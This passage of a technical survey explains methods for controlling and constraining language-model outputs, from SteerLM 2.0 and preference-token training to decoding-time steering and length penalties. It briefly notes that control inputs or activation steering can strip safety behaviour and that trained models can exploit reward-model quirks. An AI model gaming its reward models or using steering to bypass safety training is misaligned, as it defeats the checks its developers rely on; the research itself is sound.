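Ignoring the scores raises the training loss only slightly. A rating with five possible values carries at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, of information about the answer, so a model that predicts as well as possible from the prompt alone has a loss at most 1.6 nats higher per answer, on average, than one that also uses the rating. If a 200-token answer has a loss of 1 nat per token, that is under 1% of the total, and five such ratings together account for at most about 4%. The verbosity result shows that training does teach the model to use the scores to some extent, but a model can fit its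 data well while following the requested scores only loosely.

### SteerLM 2.0

SteerLM 2.0 starts by asking what a model that followed the request perfectly would do. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \ \propto\ P(a \mid x, y)\; P(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the answer. The other factor is the probability that the answer, once written, would receive the requested scores. Suppose a model explains gravity in technical language 90% of the time and in plain language 10% of the time. A plain explanation has a 60% chance of a complexity rating of 1, and a technical one has a 5% chance. For a request of 1, the products are 0.06 for plain and 0.045 for technical, so the ideal model gives the plain explanation 57% of the time. Even perfect training therefore leaves some answers off target when the ordinary model strongly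 favours another style. The product of the two factors has the same exponential form as the solution to the RLHF problem, with log P(*a* | *x*, *y*) as the reward and β equal to 1.

The attribute model outputs one number per attribute, not a probability, so Wang and colleagues spread each prediction over the rating scale. They rescale the prediction to a number *r* between 0 and 1 and use a Beta distribution with parameters 24*r* and 24(1 − *r*). For a predicted rating of 3 out of 4, the distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points. They chose 24 to match the spread in the training data.

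Training then pulls the network towards the ideal distribution. For each prompt, the original SteerLM model *Q′* writes ten answers, and each gets a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid x, y_i)\; P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

The trainer rescales the ten weights to sum to 1, then subtracts the share that the current network would give each answer from that answer's weight. At the start, every share is 0.1, so an answer with a weight of 0.4 becomes more likely and one with a weight of 0.02 becomes less likely. Unlike fine-tuning, this step checks the model's own answers and gives more weight to those whose predicted scores match the request. Khalifa and colleagues trained towards their target distribution in much the same way.

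The experiments provide little evidence about control, however. The theory requires training on many combinations of attribute values, but the team used only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and complexity and verbosity set to 2. Their benchmark comparisons with DPO and PPO measure answer quality at that setting, but don't test whether requesting complexity 1 now produces simpler answers than before.

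### Control inputs in preference pairs

A developer can also put the request into the preference data. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, first fine-tune a model on prompts that carry tokens such as "helpfulness 5" or "harmlessness 1", much as SteerLM does. They then run DPO on pairs whose winner depends on the tokens. Each answer gets a total of $\sum_i \omega_i g_i$, where ω_i is the weight on objective *i* and

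$$g_i = \begin{cases} -k_i\,|s_i - a_i| & \text{if the prompt requests level } a_i \\ s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *s_i* is the answer's score and *k_i* sets how strictly the request applies. The answer should match the levels given in the prompt and score as high as possible on everything else.

Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, answer B scores 3 and 4, both weights are one half, and *k* is 1. If the prompt requests a helpfulness of 5, A wins by 1.5 to 1. If it requests 3, B wins by 2 to 0.5. A model that ignored the token could not get both pairs right, so this training pushes it to follow the token much more strongly than fine-tuning does. However, the penalty for missing a requested level has a fixed strength, which does not increase when the model keeps missing. In a sensitivity test, stricter settings of *k* improved control throughout, but answer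 quality rose at first and then fell.

The team trained Mistral-7B on 120,000 pairs and had GPT-4 grade answers out of 10. They measured helpfulness with MT Bench, honesty with a benchmark of factual questions, and harmlessness with 200 prompts designed to bypass safety training. Curry-DPO, which trains on the objectives in stages, had the highest average score of the baselines trained on the same data.

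| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Requesting helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Requesting honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Requesting harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The tokens work, since each request gives the best score on its own objective. Guo and colleagues also report an average of 7.69, well above every baseline, but this combines the helpfulness score from the first request, the honesty score from the second and the harmlessness score from the third. A chatbot could match it only if something recognised the type of each prompt and set the token accordingly. No single request in the table has a higher average than Curry-DPO, so the results show good control but not a better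 trade-off at any one setting.

Rewards-in-Context, which Rui Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the user state how much each objective matters. According to *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the method learns a mapping from those weights to target reward scores, writes the targets into the prompt, and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning. It needs reward models rather than human ratings, and one trained model serves every user. But the developer has to know the range of each reward, and no training step explicitly pushes rewards above those in the training examples.

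### Requesting a level and requesting a weight

A SteerLM user sets a level, such as a complexity of 1, while a Rewards-in-Context user sets a weight. These can produce very different results. Suppose a model always gives the answer with the highest weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored out of 10, and the user weights them equally.

| Prompt | Possible answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight score |
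|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is gravity? | Full explanation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Refusal | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| How do I pick a lock? | Full instructions | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| | General principles | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| | Refusal | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

The same weights produce a harmlessness of 10 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. If the user instead asked for a harmlessness of at least 7, they would still get the full explanation of gravity, but only the general principles of lock-picking. To get the same lock-picking answer with weights, the user would have to put between 57% and 62.5% of the weight on harmlessness, and that range would differ for another prompt.

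Levels, unlike weights, need an absolute scale, because a score of 7 has to mean the same thing on every prompt. This is a problem for scores from an ordinary reward model, which have no fixed zero. Absolute ratings, like those the HelpSteer annotators gave, remove most of this problem.

### Bounding the distance from the request

The method in *One Model for All*, called Multi-Objective Control (MOC), takes weights as its input but partly treats them as levels. The weights *p*₁ to *p_N* add up to 1 and appear in front of the prompt. MOC maximises all the rewards under the condition that

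$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{E}[R_i] - p_i\big)^2 \ \le\ \phi$$

where *R_i* is a normalised reward and φ is 0.1. This is a constraint in the sense of the earlier sections, with one condition for each set of weights that the model must learn.

He and colleagues consider a Lagrangian method too inefficient for so many conditions. They relax the problem and maximise the weighted rewards minus a penalty on any distance beyond φ. At each step, they choose the balance between these two terms that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless that gradient is zero, following it improves both terms. Full gradients for a large network would take too much computation, so they find the balance from the advantages, which PPO already calculates.

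Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty's weight in this balance does not accumulate while a violation lasts. A bigger violation can even get a smaller weight. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and the penalty's is twice as long, the penalty gets a weight of only one fifth. The researchers state that the relaxed problem is not equivalent to the constrained one.

The normalisation can also prevent the condition from holding for every request. The published formula subtracts the running average of the reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. An average reward therefore becomes 1, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 corresponds to a reward two below. If the running average keeps up with the model, normalised rewards average about 1 while the requested weights average 0.5. The left-hand side must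 then average at least 0.25 across the requests, so a bound of 0.1 cannot hold for all of them. The penalty still acts most strongly against objectives with low weights, which helps to put the results in the right order, but developers cannot assume that the trained model stays within φ.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B with two pairs of objectives and eleven sets of weights, ranging from all the weight on one objective to all on the other. The baselines were Rewards-in-Context, separate RLHF runs at five fixed weights, and Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters. *Hypervolume* measures the area of outcomes that a method matches or beats with at least one of its settings. Kendall's τ is 1 if the results are in exactly the order the weights imply.

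| Measure | Objectives | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | RLHF at fixed weights | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Kendall's τ | Humour, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

MOC has the best front on both pairs, by a wide margin on humour. It also kept the right order on four sets of random weights not seen in training, and with a Qwen2.5 model it misordered only one of 55 pairs of settings. Rewards-in-Context's τ of 0.78 means that it misordered six of 55. τ depends only on order, so a model whose reading level moved from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1 in even steps would also score 1.

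Reward models did all the scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. MOC's large lead on humour could come partly from exploiting the humour classifier. The comparison with MODPO, which reaches a hypervolume of only 3.7, is not informative because the researchers trained MODPO at a single setting, while MOC covers eleven.

### Choosing which weights to train on

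MOC draws its training weights from a fixed list, and other methods draw them from a fixed distribution. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show that the best choice depends on the objectives. They trained models on weights from three Dirichlet distributions, which produce sets of weights that add up to 1. A distribution concentrated on balanced weights gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

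Their method, MAESTRO, lets an adversary choose the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_m w_m\, J_m(\pi_\theta, w)\Big]$$

*J_m* is the average reward on objective *m* when the prompt states the weights *w*, and α sets the shape of the distribution. Training starts with all weights equally likely. In each round, the adversary draws eight prompts with random weights, scores the model's answers and shifts α towards the weights with the lowest returns. PPO then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. The method scores each answer on each objective by roughly the share of the batch it beats, so that an objective with large reward values doesn't dominate the adversary's choice.

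The adversary selects weights that give a low return, but a low return does not always mean the model is poorly trained at those weights. If two objectives conflict, balanced weights may give a lower return than extreme ones even for a perfect model, and the adversary will keep selecting them although little is left to gain. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable return would avoid this, but finding that return requires training a separate model for each set of weights. Limits on α keep the distribution from collapsing onto a single point, so the model still trains on other weights.

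Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama-2-7B with two assistant datasets and a summarisation task. They compared it with the three baselines from the MOC experiments, Bone Soups (a refinement of Rewarded Soups) and Panacea (which builds the weights into the network's layers). MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives over five random seeds, though Bone Soups came close on humour and helpfulness. On BeaverTails, one of the assistant datasets, MAESTRO also did best when each method was judged on the weights where it performed worst. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context and 101.94 for eleven separate RLHF runs. The comparison did not include MOC, so it's unclear which of the two 2026 methods gives better control.

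The researchers also rescored the existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply. This suggests that Rewards-in-Context had learned the quirks of its own reward models, and it makes MAESTRO's lead more credible than if only the training reward models had been used to measure it.

One of their examples shows that a weight does not specify how harmless an answer must be. The prompt asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Hunting these animals is legal in many places, and the equal-weight answer was probably harmless enough. But when helpfulness has no weight, the unhelpfulness of a refusal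 does not count against it.

### Linked attributes and rare combinations

A control input for one objective can also affect the others. In the table for Controllable Preference Optimization, requesting harmlessness 5 cut helpfulness to 4.09 and honesty to 6.37, although the prompt did not request a reduction in either. The helpfulness score comes from MT Bench, where most questions cover ordinary subjects such as writing and mathematics, so the request made the model worse at tasks with little potential for harm.

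Models that learn control inputs by imitation can struggle to change one attribute without changing another, partly because the attributes are correlated in the training data. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.85 in the HelpSteer ratings and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. At a correlation of 0.94, answers with the same helpfulness rating typically differ in correctness by only about 0.4 points on the 0–4 scale. The model sees almost no answers that are high on one and low on the other, so it can't learn how to change just one. Few developers want to separate helpfulness from correctness, but the same problem affects more useful pairs. If the simple answers in a dataset are also short, for example, the model has few examples of answers that are both simple and thorough. In HelpSteer2, however, complexity and verbosity are nearly independent of helpfulness, with correlations of 0.18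 and 0.06.

Rare combinations of attribute levels are a wider problem. Five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations. If HelpSteer's 37,120 answers were evenly spread, each combination would have about 12 examples, but they are far from even. In HelpSteer2, the average complexity rating is 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so a request for 4 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Wang and colleagues found that requesting 2 for both complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting 4 for both. They attribute this to the longer and more complex answers in the new data, but a shortage of examples at the extreme would have the same effect. A benchmark average at one setting can't reveal such gaps. To find them, a developer would have to request the combinations that matter and score each one separately.

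SteerLM 2.0, MOC and MAESTRO depend less on the original data because they score answers that the model writes during training. They still can't reinforce a kind of answer that the model never produces. Some control inputs are also impossible to satisfy, because for some prompts no answer is both fully helpful and completely harmless.

### Who sets the input

A control input limits a model only while someone sets it properly, whereas a limit built in by training applies to every user. Guo and colleagues asked their model for ways to hide money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty at 5 and no harmlessness token, they got recommendations for offshore accounts, shell companies and cryptocurrency. When they added harmlessness at 5, they got a reply that hiding money was illegal, with suggestions for lawful ways to protect wealth. They name deliberate misuse as a limitation of the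 method and advise developers to think carefully before giving full access to the controls.

Hiding the controls from users only partly solves the problem. MAESTRO's input is ordinary text, such as an instruction to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful, which users can type into any chat window. Special tokens are safer if the software strips them from users' messages, but anyone who can download the model can set them freely. Training can increase the risk by including dangerous settings. MOC's training includes a harmlessness weight of zero, which its formula converts into a target well below the average harmlessness score.

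A developer can leave such settings out of the training data, but the network may still respond to values it was not trained on. It is safer to reserve control inputs for properties that users may reasonably choose. For the tutor, the developer would put the reading level in the prompt, train the limit on harm into the model, and then test that limit at every reading level offered.

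## Steering the output during generation

A model must be trained on control inputs before it can follow them. Decoding-time steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add a limit to a model that someone else trained and change that limit between requests. Steering can act on finished answers, on next-token probabilities, or on *activations*, the internal values from which the model computes those probabilities.

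### Choosing among complete answers

The least invasive method is best-of-*n* sampling with a filter. For the children's tutor, the software could draw 20 answers, discard any above a fifth-grade reading level, and return the most helpful of the rest. Every answer it returns meets the limit, at least according to the readability formula. But the filter can only choose from what the model writes. If 10% of the model's answers are simple enough, all 20 will be too difficult 12% of the time. If only 1% are simple enough, that happens 82% of the time, and the product needs a fallback, such as drawing more answers or refusing.

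A filter that uses a learned cost model is less secure. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, the harmful ones always have higher rewards, and the cost model wrongly passes one harmful answer in ten. If the software returned a random answer that passed, 9% of returned answers would be harmful. If it instead returns the highest-reward answer that passed, it will return a harmful one whenever the cost model wrongly passes at least one of the 20 sampled answers, which happens 64% of the time. This percentage rises as more answers are sampled, so over-optimisation can occur without any training.

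To limit the average cost, a softer rule keeps the answer with the highest combined score, *r* − λ*C*. This only approximates the ideal constrained model π_λ. In the earlier three-answer example, best-of-4 returns the harmful answer 94% of the time if λ is below 1, 31% if it is between 1 and 2, and 6% if it is above 2. π_λ returns it exactly 20% of the time at λ = 2.77, so best-of-4 is much more cautious at the same λ. The jumps between these rates average out over many prompts with finely graded scores. Drawing one of the *n* answers with probability proportional to exp((*r* − λ*C*)/β) instead would also get closer to π_λ as *n* grows.

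### Calibrating the multiplier with LARA

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), from Chittepu and colleagues, finds λ for this selection rule. It minimises the same dual function as MoCAN, using 20 stored answers from the unmodified model for each of 2,000 calibration prompts. A binary search finds the λ at which the average cost meets the limit. To allow for differences between the calibration prompts and real ones, the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. LARA then uses λ to choose among new answers instead of training the model with it.

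They tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and repeated the check of the limit on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the results for the smaller Llama model with best-of-20 selection:

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
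| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost stayed just below every limit that the method could meet. Some of this small margin may come from the deliberately high estimate of λ. The table also shows that selection could do little to reduce cost, since even a multiplier of 17 lowered the average by only about one point compared with ignoring cost.

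LARA's limits are hard to interpret because its cost models, like the one in HC-RLHF, learned only from comparisons. The limits were set at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen to suit what each starting model could reach. LARA also limits only the average cost. It doesn't state a confidence level as HC-RLHF does, or control the worst answers as RAD does.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error, but it is far too loose to be useful for samples of this size, so the evidence for the calibration comes from the experiments. Suppose rewards lie between −3 and 3, costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is below 2 and β is 1. With 20 answers per prompt, the bound on the error in average cost is more than 50 million, although two costs can differ by at most 2.

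The researchers also used 1,024 test prompts to compare LARA with constrained training. When the Safe RLHF project's published reward and cost models scored the answers, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, but *Safe RLHF* had the best trade-off. GPT-4o-mini also ranked *Safe RLHF* first and rated LARA about level with SafeDPO, even though LARA doesn't change the model's weights.

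### Reweighting tokens

Selection discards most of the text it pays for. Token-level methods instead change the probabilities while the model is writing. Bayes' theorem, which SteerLM 2.0 applies to whole answers, gives the rule for a single token *v* after the text so far, $y_{<t}$:

$$P(v \mid y_{<t},\ \text{property}) \ \propto\ P(v \mid y_{<t})\; P(\text{property} \mid y_{<t}, v)$$

The first factor is the probability the language model gives to *v*. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the property if the model writes *v* next and then continues normally. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the chances that the finished text will have the property are 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives new probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, so the token that was less likely is now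 more likely.

FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, applies this rule using a *future discriminator*, a classifier that predicts from unfinished text whether the finished text will have the property. A developer can control a different property by swapping in another classifier.

The same idea works for graded scores. Let *F* be the average of the exponential weight over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text:

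$$F(y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \,\middle|\, x,\, y_{<t}\right]$$

The ideal rule multiplies each token's probability by *F* with the token added, divided by *F* without it. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values of *F* cancel, leaving the last divided by the first. The last is the exponential weight of the finished answer, and the first is Z_λ(x), so the resulting distribution is exactly π_λ, the one that constrained training aims at. If *F* were known exactly, steering token by token would therefore be as good as perfect training.

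Nobody can compute *F* exactly, because it averages over every possible continuation. *Controlled decoding*, introduced by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues in 2023, trains a *value function* to predict the average future score from unfinished text, and uses the exponential of that prediction. This can rank tokens differently from *F*, which averages the exponentials of the scores. Suppose only harm counts, with λ and β both at 1. After token A, the finished answer has a cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability. After token B, the cost is always 1.5. A's average cost is 2, so a rule based on averages favours B by a factor of 1.6. The ideal rule favours A by a factor of 2.3, because steering the later tokens reduces the probability of the harmful continuation after A from 50% to 2%.

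Other methods have a more basic problem with scoring unfinished text. ARGS uses a reward model trained only on complete answers, which may give meaningless scores halfway through a sentence. PARGS trains its reward model on partial answers but gives each one the same label as the complete answer. Harmful and harmless answers often begin with the same words, so many of these labels are wrong.

In the LARA experiments, all of these methods made the Llama model's answers more harmless but, by the published reward model, less helpful than without steering. Controlled decoding performed best, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its value function. Each method used the combined score with the calibrated λ, but they call this a heuristic because the token rules don't sample from π_λ. A developer therefore can't assume that the calibrated λ will meet the limit at the token level.

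### Setting a limit or a weight at each token

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), recalculates its multipliers at every token. It takes ten candidate tokens and lets a baseline model finish the text from each one to estimate the final score on each objective. It then computes a multiplier for each secondary objective, reweights the candidates and samples one. The expected score on each secondary objective must meet its limit for the current prompt, so high expected safety on one prompt cannot make up for low expected safety on another.

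A full search for λ at every token would take too long, so SITAlign instead minimises a quadratic approximation of the dual function around λ = 0. The resulting multiplier can be too large or too small. In the three-answer example, such an approximation gives a multiplier of 3.7 instead of 2.77, which cuts the harmful answer's probability to 9% although the limit allows 20%. If a harmful answer starts at 30% and the limit is 5%, the approximate multiplier is too small, and the probability falls only to about 12%.

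The main comparison was with *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), which Ruizhe Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. MOD combines several models, each trained for one objective. At each token, it raises each model's probabilities to the power of that model's weight, then multiplies the results. Suppose the helpful model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the harmless model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34.

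The justification is again the exponential formula. If each model is the RLHF optimum for its own reward, with the same reference model and β, the weighted product of their probabilities for whole answers gives the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. Applying the product one token at a time only approximates that optimum, because it ignores how much the models' distributions will overlap on later tokens. A user can change the weights with every request.

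In tests with Zephyr-7B and prompts from the Safe RLHF project, GPT-4 compared responses from SITAlign and MOD with those of a baseline. On helpfulness, SITAlign beat MOD's win-or-tie rate by 22.3%. It also met its harmlessness target, a win-or-tie rate of 50%. But MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so part of SITAlign's lead may come from a different trade-off between the two objectives. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until both methods were equally harmless.

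A third approach needs no outside scorer. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) puts a written principle in the prompt and derives a reward from the model's own token probabilities. This requires neither training a value function nor sampling complete continuations, but it depends on how well the model can interpret the principle.

### Tracking a safety budget

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a fixed budget of harm instead of using a multiplier. It subtracts the harm score of each piece of text from the budget and gives a very large penalty to any answer that uses the budget up. The scores must not be negative, because a harmless opening could then increase the budget for harmful text later.

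The search samples many continuations 32 tokens at a time, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. A small network, the *critic*, can predict from the language model's internal state whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished answer will be. If no continuation looks safe, the search tries once more, avoiding the tokens that failed.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"). Breaking the budget has an infinite penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty has zero probability of breaking it. The proof applies to the ideal policy, but the actual search tries a limited number of continuations and returns an answer even if none of them is safe. In the tests, 91.04% of its answers stayed within budget with Alpaca-7B as the base model, and 100% with the third-round *Safe RLHF* model, as judged by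 the same cost model that guided the search.

InferenceGuard had higher safety rates than best-of-*n*, beam search and ARGS, each with a Lagrangian penalty. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence for using budgets rather than multipliers, but they fixed the multiplier λ at 5 for all the baselines without calibrating it to the budget. Their safety-augmented versions of best-of-*n* and beam search are a better comparison, and came closer to InferenceGuard. Many of ARGS's answers were safe because they were too short to use up the budget, and their rewards were very low.

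### Changing internal activations

The most invasive methods alter the model's internal computation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, PPLM, which steered a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. PPLM starts from the same use of Bayes' theorem as FUDGE, but it adjusts the model's stored representation of the earlier text instead of multiplying the two probabilities together. At each token, a small attribute model estimates how well the text fits a property, such as a positive tone. PPLM calculates how the stored representation would have to change to improve the fit, takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, and then computes the next-token probabilities.

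The attribute model can be a list of topic words or a classifier with about 1,000 parameters. Without constraints, PPLM's update steps soon produce unrealistic text that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore adds a KL penalty to each step and blends the steered probabilities with the original ones. It can also discard repetitive samples. A developer can reduce toxicity by using a toxicity classifier and reversing the direction of the updates.

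Later methods often add a fixed *steering vector* to the activations, such as the difference between the model's average activations with and without a property. Adding several vectors at once works poorly because they interfere with each other. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which trains one small classifier on all the properties and uses its gradient to adjust the activations, as PPLM does.

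The researchers tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. With one target tone on OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised a separate classifier's probability for that tone by 0.37, against 0.11 for averaged steering vectors. With two tones, the gains were 0.21 and 0.13, and with three they fell to 0.09 and 0.04. For pairs of tones on Mistral-7B, the averaged vectors did better, by 0.12 to 0.09. For the combinations where the two methods differed most, the researchers also asked a language model which method had followed the target better. Its answer matched the classifier's in only 10 of 15 cases, so some of the measured change may not be visible in the text.

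Strong steering damages fluency. When Oozeer and colleagues took several large steps, the text soon became incoherent and the overall score fell to zero. The best strength depended heavily on the layer. It was 0.7 for layer 4 and 25 for layer 27. They set the strength by searching for the largest value at which GPT-4o-mini still judged the text coherent. This search doesn't measure how much of the intended property the text gains.

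At the chosen strengths, K-Steering left accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions unchanged, at 57.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, while steering vectors lowered it to between 52.8% and 55.5%. However, the sample had only 171 questions, and K-Steering's score was identical to three decimal places for one, two and three tones. This suggests that K-Steering hardly affected these answers, so the test is weak evidence about tasks where it does change the output.

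Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, try to prevent such damage by penalising changes in token probabilities. Their method, MISVO, adds a vector to the activations just before the output layer and adjusts it over several rounds of sampled answers. They note that vectors added there generally can't produce the ideal exponential distribution, so the method searches for the closest distribution these vectors can produce.

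The penalty is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. It is zero when every logit rises equally, because the probabilities don't change. The penalty is close to the KL divergence for small changes but can greatly underestimate it for large ones. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.001, raising its logit by 10 raises its probability to 96%. The KL divergence is then 6.4, while the penalty is 0.05. The researchers say their approximation holds only for small interventions.

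Across four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, MISVO achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings. Its text was about as varied and coherent as that of best-of-*n* with the same number of sampled answers. The reward was the same score that MISVO optimised, and the experiments didn't limit a second objective. A developer could use *r* − λ*C* as the reward, but would need trial runs with the steered model to calibrate λ, because the formula for π_λ doesn't describe that model's output.

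### Latency and unprotected weights

Steering adds computation to every request. Best-of-20 generates and scores 20 answers to return one. These can run in parallel given enough hardware, but the user sees nothing until all 20 have been scored. InferenceGuard with 128 continuations per block generates 128 tokens for each token it keeps, and up to twice as many if it has to retry. SITAlign needs even more computation. If it completes the text once for each of ten candidate tokens at every step, a 200-token answer requires about 200,000 generated tokens for each objective.

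Methods that read the model's internal state avoid most of this sampling. For the LARA experiments, Chittepu and colleagues built a version of controlled decoding that predicts the value of every possible next token in one pass, which made it faster than ARGS and PARGS. PPLM and K-Steering compute gradients, and their computation grows with the number of steps. MISVO needs as many sampled answers as best-of-*n*, but each round can start only after the previous one has been scored.

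The limit also exists only in the software around the model. Anyone who runs the weights without that software, such as an outsider who downloaded the model or a colleague building a second product on it, gets the original behaviour. Access to the weights also allows steering in the opposite direction. Oozeer and colleagues warn that people could misuse their method, K-Steering, to break models' safety training, as Nathalie Kirch and colleagues did with the technique it extends. Steering is therefore safer as an addition to constrained training than as a replacement for it, especially for a model that others can download.

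## Limiting response length: one objective, every method

Length is the easiest secondary objective to measure because a program can count tokens exactly. A model therefore has no learned score to exploit, and anyone can check whether an answer met its limit. Researchers have tried every family of methods to control it, but it is still difficult to shorten answers without removing something the reader or the model needed.

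### How preference training lengthens answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compares the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in two public datasets. Preferred answers were slightly longer in both, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogues with an assistant and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO training on this data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones, and a weaker KL penalty made them even longer.

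The researchers used DPO's implicit reward to explain how a length gap of 5 to 8% in the data could lead to a doubling in response length. Length had little or no correlation with that reward on the dataset's answers, but it explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on answers written by the trained model. A developer who checks only held-out preference pairs would therefore miss the problem.

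The size of the increase varies between models. On the MultiPref dataset, *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO added 96 tokens to the average answer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens for one with 8 billion. The direction of a reward model's length bias varies too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and only 49.5% when it was the concise one. For Skywork-Qwen, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. Adding a length penalty to Skywork-Qwen's reward would worsen its bias towards concise answers.

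### Comparing answers at equal length

Judges also tend to favour long answers, so a higher win rate may reflect only their length. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise, and its win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. Prompting it to be detailed raised the rate to 64.3%.

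Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function flattens, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average recomputed with Δ set to zero. If a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6, its raw win rate is 61% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

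The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase is borderline, with a p-value of 0.07 over 38 models.

However, regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers win because they cover more, the formula attributes some of that real advantage to length. The corrected score still responds to length, too. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for shorter or longer answers, though some of this difference may reflect a change in quality.

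### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues built the penalty into the DPO loss. They subtract α for every token, so that training maximises *r*(*x*, *y*) − α|*y*| minus the usual KL penalty, where |*y*| is the answer's length. This is MODPO with negative length as the auxiliary score, so the derivation is the same. The Z(x) terms cancel again, but the two answers differ in length, which leaves a margin:

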